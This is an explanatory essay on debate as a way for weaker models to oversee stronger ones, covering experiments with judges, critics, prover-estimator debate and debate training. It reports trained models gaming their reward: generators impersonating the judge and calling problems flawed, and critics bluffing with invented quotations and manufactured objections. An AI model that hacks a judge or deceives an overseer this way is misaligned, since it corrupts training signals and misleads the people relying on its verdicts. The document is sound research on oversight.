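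When the judge cannot see the passage, an opponent can help by quoting what the other side leaves out. Suppose the question is whether a character was at home at three o'clock, and the passage says that she left at noon and came back at two. A consultant defending the wrong answer can quote only the sentence about her leaving, but an opponent can quote the one about her return. In the experiments with language models, a program also checked that each quotation appeared in the passage, so the judge could rely on both sentences without trusting either debater.

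### The same test with nothing hidden

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind paper, tested debate with and without hidden information. It turned nine datasets into questions with two possible answers and sampled 128 questions for each. Three tasks hid an article from the judge. The other six hid nothing; five covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and one used images. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides for three rounds, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5.

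When the article was hidden, every judge except Gemma, the weakest, was more accurate after a debate than after consultancy or with no help. But all four were most accurate when they read the article themselves, including Gemma, which was weaker than the two models debating.

When no information was hidden from the judge, debate lost most of its advantage over the unaided judge. On the five text tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1) and made both Gemma and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate. One p-value just under 0.05 among several comparisons is weak evidence of a benefit. On the image task, the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.11). Debate still beat consultancy, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

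The judges may have lacked practice at judging debates, since developers train and select models largely on answering questions directly. The researchers suspect that some training in judging would help. They also found that telling judges to reason step by step tended to lower accuracy or leave it unchanged, perhaps because a weak judge then relies on its own reasoning over the better reasoning it was given.

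Given these results, the experiments by Michael, Khan and their colleagues are good evidence that opposing debaters can bring out the relevant parts of a text the judge hasn't read, but much weaker evidence that opposition helps a judge check reasoning about material it can already see. An unaided judge is also an easy baseline to beat when it can't read the passage the questions are about.

Still, a supervisor often can't read everything. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to software. A critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The author defends it by tracing the function and citing a library's documentation, and the critic replies that the installed version of the library differs from the documented one. A person can settle that point quickly without understanding the rest of the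 code. This judge has access to all the code, but its size has much the same effect as hiding a passage.

### When the model picks its own answer

In practice, a model would usually defend the answer it prefers. The DeepMind researchers approximated this by selecting the consultancies and debates in which the model argued for the answer it gave when asked directly. That answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions.

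Judges tended to believe the consultant whether or not it was right. In debate they rejected wrong answers far more often, but they also rejected right ones somewhat more often. Whether this raises overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right in the first place. If the model is right on a share s of the questions, and debate costs the judge a points on those and gains it b points on the others, then:

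change in accuracy = (1 − s) × b − s × a

At s = 0.84, b has to be more than 5.25 times a for overall accuracy to rise, so a loss of 4 points on the right answers cancels a gain of 21 points on the wrong ones. This helps explain why debate caught more errors here without making the judges more accurate overall. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the best debate judge only matched its accuracy in consultancy, and the weaker judges did worse. Debate could still be the better choice where approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

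### Five pairings on code and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues studied the same question in 2026 with newer models and harder tasks, again hiding nothing from the judge. They used 976 programming problems, including the tree problem, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. An answer is correct only if every cell matches.

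In each of the five pairings, the debating model was stronger than the judge. Each debate had two rounds of speeches and a critic that was free to agree with the answer, while consultancy left out the critic.

Simple accuracy would be misleading here. In one of the programming experiments, almost three quarters of the programs were right, so a judge that approved everything would have scored almost 75% without catching a single mistake. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 instead, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. They calculate an F1 score for each of the two groups and average them:

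F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + errors)

Hits are the answers in the group that the judge labels correctly, and errors are all the incorrect programs it approves and all the correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that approved every program in this experiment would score 0.42. The table converts the published error rates for Qwen3.5-122B, paired with the judge Qwen3.5-35B, into approximate counts per 1,000 programs.

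| | Right programs approved | Right programs rejected | Wrong programs approved | Wrong programs rejected | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 702 | 35 | 160 | 103 | 0.70 |
| Debate | 703 | 34 | 87 | 176 | 0.83 |

The judge assessed correct programs almost exactly as before, but it caught many more of the incorrect ones. Accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points and macro-F1 by about 14.

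Debate raised macro-F1 on three of the five pairings and had no detectable effect on the other two. In the next table, the scores for the bare answer and the critic are also calculated from the published error rates. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked something itself, such as by tracing a program on an input.

| Debater and judge | Judge with bare answer | Critic | Gain in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Wrong answers approved, as a share of all answers | Judge checked for itself |
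|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 0.66 | 0.86 | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 0.74 | 0.90 | +14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 0.62 | 0.74 | +15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 0.79 | 0.73 | +1.4 points | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
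| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 0.73 | 0.74 | −0.2 points | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

With a simpler judge prompt, the gain on the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, so the gains ranged from about 7 to 16 points.

### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic led the unaided judge by 12 to 20 points, and the judges nearly always did their own checking. In the other two, the critic had little or no lead, and the judges checked less once a critic was present. When gpt-oss-20B saw only the answer and the critic's first message, it did its own checking in 16% of its correct verdicts.

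Models check answers better than they produce them, but this doesn't explain why debate helps, because it was true in all five pairings, including the two that gained nothing. Debate also doesn't need a debater that solves many more problems than the judge. Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% of the programming problems and its judge 65.2%, a gap of 8.5 points, while the smaller Qwen pairing had a gap of 13.2 points and didn't benefit.

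But there were only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more. The pairings that gained were also the most capable ones. Elasky and colleagues describe the null results as failures to use the critic's signal, but the gpt-oss critic was a worse classifier than its judge working alone, so a judge that simply copied it would have lost accuracy. Careful checking might still have helped, because a critic that is worse on average can be right where the judge is wrong.

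The figures for checking are also rough. Claude Opus read the transcripts and classified the judges' behaviour, and nobody has yet compared its labels with human ones. One of the judges it rated most highly was another Claude Opus model. For code, it read only about 20 transcripts for each type of verdict. Sampling alone can't explain the fall from 82% to 31%, but it may explain smaller differences.

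In all three pairings that gained, debate reduced the approval of wrong answers by 7 to 10 points compared with consultancy. This matters for training because each approval of a wrong answer rewards a mistake. The comparison with the bare answer is less uniform. On the puzzles, Opus 4.5 rejected many right answers when it saw only the bare answer. Explanations from the proposer corrected most of this but also led it to approve more wrong answers. Debate then reduced wrong approvals to 18.5% of all answers, still above the 16.0% for the bare answer, so this judge improved on the bare answer only by accepting more right answers.

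Elasky and colleagues ran a preliminary test with two consultants on the programming problems to see whether extra text and computation explained the gain. Each consultant wrote and defended its own program without seeing the other's. With the larger Qwen pairing, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717, but the change was not significant (p = 0.24). With the smaller pairing, it fell from 0.694 to 0.638 (p = 0.003). Adding a second consultant therefore did not produce the gain that a critic did on these problems, although there is no such test for the puzzles.

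### What happened in the transcripts

An objection is easiest to check when it gives a specific input on which a program fails. The program that wrongly printed 4 for the input 0 set m to 1, doubled m while m was smaller than the input n, and printed 4 × m. When n = 0, m stays at 1 because 1 is not smaller than 0, so the program prints 4.

The gpt-oss critic gave this input in its last speech but wrongly predicted an output of 0. Tracing the program would have shown the judge both the critic's mistake and that the program was still wrong. Instead, the judge attacked a different formula from one of the critic's earlier speeches. The judge's table, with its invented rule for 0, looked like a real check, so a supervisor would find this failure harder to recognise than if the judge had only reported that the critic disagreed.

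The tree problem is the paper's main example of success. According to the summary, the critic raised the objection about the lower bound, but in the full transcript in the appendix, it officially agreed with the wrong program. It had traced the input n = 2, s = 2 and accepted the answer "Yes", although the only tree with two nodes has a sum of 3. While preparing its speech, it worked out the correct bound and saw that the program should reject this input, but it kept its verdict because it had been instructed not to change position.

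The judge then found the error with its own test input. It also marked the critic's verdict wrong and singled out its faulty trace of n = 2, s = 2. That trace may have directed the judge to the lower bound, in which case the judge benefited from the critic's mistake rather than from an objection.

In the paper's puzzle example, the proposer's answer placed a copy of the original grid in two corners of a larger one. The Opus critic questioned whether the second copy belonged there but agreed with the answer because it couldn't prove the copy was wrong. The judge checked this doubt, found that the original grid appeared only once in each training example, and rejected the answer, which had 165 wrong cells. In consultancy, the judge had approved the same answer after checking only the parts that the consultant had already checked.

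In both examples, the critic's verdict was wrong, so the judge needed to examine the details of what the critic had looked at. The examples are therefore poor evidence for the idea that a critic names a flaw and the judge confirms it. But they don't undermine the statistics, which show that the judges who gained from debate ended up about as accurate as their critics.

Critics can also invent flaws. On a problem called "The Tournament", a Qwen critic tracing a correct program left out a step that reduces a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. Such false objections made up 3% to 11% of critics' decisions on code and less than 2% on the puzzles. Elasky and colleagues think the rate is higher on code because a false trace looks plausible to a judge that can't run the program, whereas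 several worked examples quickly expose a false rule for a puzzle.

### One critique or a full debate

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Elasky and colleagues compared the full debate with a version in which the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening assessment. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict in both versions in 94% to 99% of cases, and macro-F1 did not differ significantly. For the larger Qwen pairing, macro-F1 was 0.846 in the short version and 0.833 in the full debate.

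The rebuttals did change the verdicts of the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B. They turned 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, but did not make it more accurate overall. Cutting debates from three rounds to one also made no significant difference in the DeepMind experiments.

A single critique is therefore better value for grading answers. A critique and verdict from the Opus models cost about $0.76 per puzzle, compared with $1.55 for the full debate. These experiments also provide little support for the back-and-forth that Irving and colleagues proposed. However, the debaters had no training in debate, and further rounds might still be useful during training.

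The critique's value also depends on the judge. Elasky and colleagues kept the speeches from the larger Qwen pairing and changed only the judge or its prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test; the simpler prompt omitted these instructions.

| Judge and prompt | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | +0.140 |
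| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | +0.073 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | +0.033 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | +0.019 (not significant) |

Debate scored about the same every time, while consultancy improved with either change. Using the stronger model as the judge gives most of the benefit without a critic. The case for debate is strongest when no judge as capable as the debaters is available, or when nobody trusts the stronger model to judge. The simpler prompt, however, lowered the scores of gpt-oss-20B, partly because that judge then produced more verdicts in an unreadable format.

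Errors in the answer key can also distort these measurements. In earlier experiments on another set of programming tasks, BigCodeBench, the judge appeared to approve 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tasks. One task required a list of dates including both the first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test was written to accept only nine. The debaters wrote correct programs and the judge approved them, but these approvals were counted as errors. A review found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

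### Flaws that nobody can find

In all these cases, someone could find the flaw, but in an obfuscated argument neither debater can find it, even when both know it exists.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to explain the problem. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can quickly show that the number has factors by running the Miller–Rabin test, but the test doesn't reveal them. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of the ten claims is false. Bob would have to factor the number to identify the false claim, and RSA encryption is secure only because nobody knows a fast way to do that.

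If Bob challenges a range at random, he will probably pick one where Alice is right. She divides that range again, and they repeat the process until the judge tests a single number, finds that it is not a factor, and declares Alice the winner. In Irving and colleagues' prime-counting game, Bob always knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. If the honest debater doesn't know where the error is, a false claim can survive even though he is sure that it is false.

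One solution, used in Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's 2023 protocols, is to make the prover write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any part of it. This prevents Alice from hiding the flaw in steps she never spells out, but it gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that nobody has to write or read the whole argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short path through the argument but doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. He only has to give reasonable probabilities.

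1. Alice, the prover, states her answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false among the smaller claims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, and Alice named the right direction, she gains and Bob loses by the size of the difference.
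4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with Bob's probability for that claim.
5. At the end, a person judges the smallest claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the person's verdict.

In the example with ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one of Alice's claims is false, and that each is equally likely to be false. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the chance that all ten are true is zero. This agrees with his first estimate that the number is not prime, so Alice can't catch him in a contradiction.

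Alice could pick one range and say that 90% is too low. If she has no idea where the factor is, she will be right nine times out of ten and gain 0.1 each time, but lose 0.9 the tenth time. On average she gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, Bob can use a limited amount of computation beyond Alice's to find probabilities that she can't profitably challenge.

The drawback is that Bob can use the same tactic against a true argument. Small doubts about each of ten claims may be enough to sink the conclusion if all ten have to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable:

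chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any single smaller claim differs from the truth, and ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to such errors. In the example, a 10% chance of error in each claim can make the conclusion certain to be false, so ρ is 10. Suppose instead the claim is that most studies of a drug show that it works, and two thirds of them do. Overturning this claim would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. When the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects even the correct ones.

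The guarantee that the prover will learn to answer correctly rests on several assumptions:

- The prover can answer correctly every smaller claim that might come up, on nearly all questions.
- It can find a stable way to break down the argument.
- Each claim splits into only a few smaller ones. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.
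- The person's verdicts on the smallest claims are right.
- Training reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover has the best strategy it can find, given that the estimator will respond as well as possible to whatever strategy the prover chooses.

These requirements are demanding. An honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1 ÷ ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels in the argument. In the drug example, where ρ is 4 and there are five levels, that is 1/4,096, although the final round alone can be worth up to 1. The theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers in this case only if the prover's knowledge and the argument's stability each fail on no more than about 2.4 questions in a million. These are worst-case bounds, so a real system might do much better, but training would have to detect a very small advantage.

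The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the main theorem of the earlier preprint, which defined stability in a way that didn't support the proof.

It is unclear how often unfindable flaws occur in practice. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments endorsed a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of all cases, but the data don't show whether the critics couldn't have found those flaws or merely overlooked them. The critics could also only agree or disagree. A critic that gave a probability, as Bob does, could indicate to the judge that a flaw is likely without having to invent a specific one.

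## What happens when models are trained to win debates

Most of the debaters described so far were ordinary language models prompted to debate, and winning did not change how they argued later. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, however, debaters learn from self-play, and each win makes similar arguments more likely in future. Training makes a judge's errors more harmful because the debaters can learn to cause them.

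### How a small weakness grows

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and its judge approves 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Nobody has noticed that the judge approves 60% of wrong answers that include a claim that an examiner has already confirmed them. If only one answer in a hundred includes this claim, the weakness lowers the judge's accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

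In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and an algorithm makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. If the judge's approval is the reward, adding the false claim to every answer raises the average reward from 0.62 to 0.78. To gain as much without the claim, the model would have to answer 83% of the questions correctly instead of 60%. Adding the claim to every answer also lowers the judge's accuracy from 86% to 70%, although the judge hasn't changed. Judge hacking like this is a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

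Unlike a mathematical technique, a trick like this works on almost any question. Kenton and colleagues found signs of this difference when they cut their training data to a fifth of its size. Models rewarded for correct answers then did much worse on new problems than on the training problems. The gap was smaller for models rewarded by a judge, which suggests ways of convincing the judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does.

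### How the reward works

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most detailed test of debate training. A generator solved mathematics problems and a critic argued against its solutions. The generator and critic were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different prompts, so every training update changed both. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training.

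The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Each round of training worked as follows:

1. The generator reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, also reasons in private, and writes a critique.
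3. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The generator's reward, r, is the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six votes favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
5. The critic loses some reward if it exceeds its word limit, and either player gets −1 if it formats its private reasoning incorrectly.

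The researchers compared debate with two other conditions. In the baseline, the judge saw only the generator's solution, without a critic. In the other, a program gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the answer key and 0 if it didn't, which shows roughly how well the generator could do with a perfect judge. In debate and in the baseline, the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

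After training, a developer would keep only the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. A companion post by Kenton and colleagues therefore compares the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The critic may even lie, as long as the generator learns to give better answers. In the earlier experiments, by contrast, debate succeeded if it led the judge to the right verdict.

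### Measuring whether the judge still works

A rising reward could mean either that the generator is solving more problems or that it is fooling the judge more often. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the answer key. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

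MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge approves, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it approves, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. The next table shows an invented example with 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones.

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Share approved | Accuracy | MCC |
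|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 630 | 70 | 60 | 240 | 69% | 87% | 0.69 |
| After hacking | 690 | 10 | 240 | 60 | 93% | 75% | 0.33 |

The generator's average reward rises from 0.69 to 0.93, although it gives no more right answers than before. The judge's accuracy is 75%, only five points above what it would score by approving everything, so the fall in MCC shows the damage more clearly.

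### Higher accuracy that lasts

In the baseline, the generator's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's MCC declined steadily. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by the 60% mark almost all did. The generator also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

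With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The impersonation disappeared, although the generator still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Its peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% with the answer key as the reward. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and perfect ones:

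(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 ÷ 4.7 = 45%

This percentage is less certain than the improvement. The figure for the answer key comes from a single training run, and the lower end of its 95% interval is 75.85%. If that were the true value, debate would have recovered about two thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but warn that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

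The lasting accuracy matters more in practice than the extra two points. A developer would need an answer key to know when to stop the baseline at its peak, and anyone who had one wouldn't need a judge. Comparing the peaks therefore overstates how well the baseline would do in real use.

Debate training was also slower. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator to write solutions. Slower learning could explain some of the delay in judge hacking. A baseline with the same low learning rate would show how much.

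Two simpler remedies without a critic did worse than the baseline. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions, but the generator learned to exploit this judge even faster. In the other, the generator had to write short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and didn't prevent the later decline.

### When the critic writes too much

In the preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer texts and won on almost all problems, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias toward longer arguments, which training rewarded the critic for exploiting. Longer critiques also contain more claims for the judge to check, so length alone may not fully explain the critic's success.

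A critic that always wins is harmful because the generator learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers:

incentive to be right = P(approve | right) − P(approve | wrong)

If the judge approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the generator's incentive to be right is the difference, 0.7. If a dominant critic reduces these rates to 4% and 1%, the incentive falls to 0.03. Most answers then get none of the eight votes, whether they are right or wrong, and the generator has almost nothing to learn from.

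The critic also has the advantage of speaking second. It can adapt its attack to the solution, while the generator must write a solution that survives any attack. This is partly intentional, since a solution should withstand strong criticism. But the critic can also use this advantage to find whatever will mislead the judge.

Word limits on the critiques restored the balance between the critic and the generator. Kenton and colleagues tested limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with no limit on the generator's solutions, and found similar peak accuracy with all three. With 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, but the generator's accuracy remained stable.

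Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players. They acknowledge that a word limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error well enough for a weak judge to understand it. A limit that keeps training stable on competition problems could therefore let through mistakes in longer or more complicated work. They suggest looking for better rules or stronger judges that would make longer critiques safe.

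### Critics that learn to object

The default prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" and instructed it to confirm correct solutions and mention only errors that changed the answer. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. A critic prompted to present the strongest evidence against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

This happens because a critic gets no reward for confirming a solution that all eight votes would favour, but gets 0.125 for a weak objection that changes even one vote. The resulting disagreement is artificial, even though the prompt asks for the opposite.

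The trained critic used two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the generator really had skipped or failed to justify, which convinced the judge, and it nitpicked the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. Nitpicking sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. The critic also used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws.

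In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. The critic then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. Its valid objections were almost all about copying mistakes, which even this judge could check. The bluffs easily swayed the judge, so the critic had little reason to examine the mathematics.

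Rewards during training could also override a prompt to give wrong answers. When Kenton and colleagues gave the generator this prompt, it initially obeyed, and sometimes revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training it ignored the prompt and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, probably because a correct solution was easier to defend. However, a critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors, since this still won votes. Overriding a prompt is a fairly mild test, and the result may not apply to a model that has learned to deceive during earlier training.

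### How a dishonest critic can still help

The generator can improve even if the critic objects to every answer, as long as the objections lower the approval rate of wrong answers more than that of right ones. Suppose a generator has learned to fool the judge, which now approves 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, so being right raises the generator's chance of approval by only 15 percentage points. A critic then objects to every answer, and the approval rates fall to 75% and 30%. The judge now rejects 25% of right answers instead of 5%, but being right raises the chance of approval by 45 points, three times as much as before.

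If 70% of the answers are right, the judge's accuracy in this example rises only from 72.5% to 73.5%. An evaluator who used the debate just to grade answers would see little benefit, but a developer who used it for training would get a much better reward signal. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, makes the same general point that a generator can improve even if the judge doesn't become more accurate, as long as the rewards are informative on average.

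The transcripts suggest how this might have happened in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Without a critic, the judge came to repeat the generator's steps and accept its unjustified claims, whereas with a critic it kept working carefully through both the solution and the critique. Even a poor objection may have made the judge recheck the mathematics, and a real error is easier to find than an imaginary one. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand the mechanism.

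The judge may also limit how much the critic can learn. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues kept the generator's solutions fixed and used the answer key to train the critic. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so fairly well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. The model could therefore recognise many errors without being able to persuade the judge of them. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change.

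When a debate is about the final answer to a mathematics problem, finding a flaw in the solution doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because faulty reasoning can still reach the right number. The judge may then have to solve the whole problem, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. On tasks such as summarising a long document, a specific flaw might count directly against the answer. But such tasks often have no clear correct answer, and the judge may find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

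### Rebuttals and the strength of the judge

Kenton and colleagues also let the generator answer the critique before the judge voted. This made no difference with the standard judge, which already did well with a single critique and had little room to improve. Rebuttals had also made little difference to verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' experiments with untrained debaters.

The rebuttal did help when the judge was weakened. The judge's MCC and the generator's accuracy both held up best with a rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, the generator was almost as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and a single critique.

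A likely reason is that the weakened judge could not recognise a bluff by itself. If the critic invents a quotation, the generator can point out that its solution never contained those words, and the judge can check this against the solution. In the transcripts with rebuttals, the judge paid more attention to the mathematical details. However, the generator also learned new ways to manipulate the judge, by writing in capitals and making accusations against the critic.

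A better judge can also reduce hacking without debate. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on grade-school mathematics with judges of different strengths and no critic. The models generally fooled the more accurate judges less thoroughly. The experiment couldn't establish whether this depended on the judge's ability or on how much more able it was than the model being trained. The difference matters for oversight because a developer can improve the judge but may not be able to keep it ahead of each new model.

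### A similar experiment with more judge hacking

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with the less favourable ones of a concurrent experiment, which also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The generator's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to write spurious, very harsh critiques, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes called the solution correct in the first and attacked it in the second, when the generator could no longer reply.

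Kenton and colleagues think the main cause was that the task was too easy. Before training, the model in the other experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could solve most of the problems and recognise most wrong solutions. They suggest that this led the researchers to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or pieces of words. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find and can gain more by inventing false ones. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, which left both players room to improve at mathematics. They also used more capable models and updated all of the models' parameters.

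No experiment has tested these explanations separately. The length of the critiques may be another cause, because the other critic could write several hundred words at a time, well over the longest limit Kenton and colleagues used. Given the results of their own runs without a limit, length could explain much of the difference.

In both experiments, the critic learned to object to correct solutions while the generator became more accurate. Their results differ on whether the judge's verdicts remain reliable. A developer who needs only a better generator might accept a less reliable judge, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who also wanted to use the trained critic to check answers.

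### Earlier training with assigned sides

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes the first successful attempt to train debaters. Two copies of Llama 3 8B argued for assigned answers to questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The only comparable earlier attempt, in 2023, did not make judges significantly more accurate.

The researchers first trained the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments. Before this training, it had agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although half of the consultants were defending a wrong answer. To train the debaters, the researchers generated two speeches at each turn, continued the debate from both, and compared the judge's final confidence in the debater's side. They then trained the model to favour the speech that had led to higher confidence.

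Before this self-play, the model won 31% of its debates against versions of itself from different stages of training. Afterward, it won 67%, and the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate. The researchers also trained consultants, which became more persuasive without making the judge more accurate.

The debaters and consultants had learned different ways to persuade. Debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before training. Consultants seemed to quote less, although the results varied widely, and 98% of the material they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. The researchers also showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Debaters' win rates with GPT-4o correlated closely with their win rates with the original judge (0.98), but the correlation was much weaker for consultants (0.51). The consultants had apparently learned to exploit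 weaknesses of the original judge, while the debaters had learned to argue in ways that persuade judges more generally.

There was little sign that the debaters helped the judge by refuting each other. The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant and 72% when the researchers averaged its verdicts on two consultants, one arguing for each answer. Its accuracy was 75% when it read both consultants together and 77% when it read a debate. Most of the improvement therefore came from seeing a case for each side. The judge was as accurate after debates with one turn, where neither side could reply, as after debates with two.

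These results show that adding an opponent can make training less likely to reward empty persuasion, at least when both sides can quote from a text. They don't show that debate teaches a model to give better answers, because the researchers chose which answer each debater had to defend. Kenton and colleagues let the generator choose its answer, so their experiment could measure whether those answers improved.

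### Does the critic need training?

Reinforcement learning is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment tested a cheaper substitute in 2026. Instead of changing a model, the researchers generated many outputs and selected the ones that the judge favoured. This is best-of-n selection. If a pool contains N answers ranked from worst to best by the judge, and a program draws n of them at random and keeps the highest-ranked, then:

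chance of choosing the answer with rank i = (i ÷ N)ⁿ − ((i − 1) ÷ N)ⁿ

In a pool of 50, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of selection when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. A larger n therefore simulates stronger training pressure. The researchers could apply this pressure to the proposer, the critic or both.

The researchers used 28 programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and formal proofs, chosen because Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved them only some of the time. The model wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500 per question. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, gave a one-word verdict, and they used the probability of "yes" as its score.

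On the programming problems, selecting solutions with the judge alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic raised accuracy instead, even though the prompt forbade the critic to concede. Since the critic objected to every solution, the benefit must have come from the content of its objections. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs, where letting the proposer think longer worked better than debate.

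Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference on average. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques gave most of the benefit, probably because it reduced random variation in the scores. Choosing the strongest critique added little except on the programming problems with rebuttals. There were too few questions, though, to rule out a small benefit or harm.

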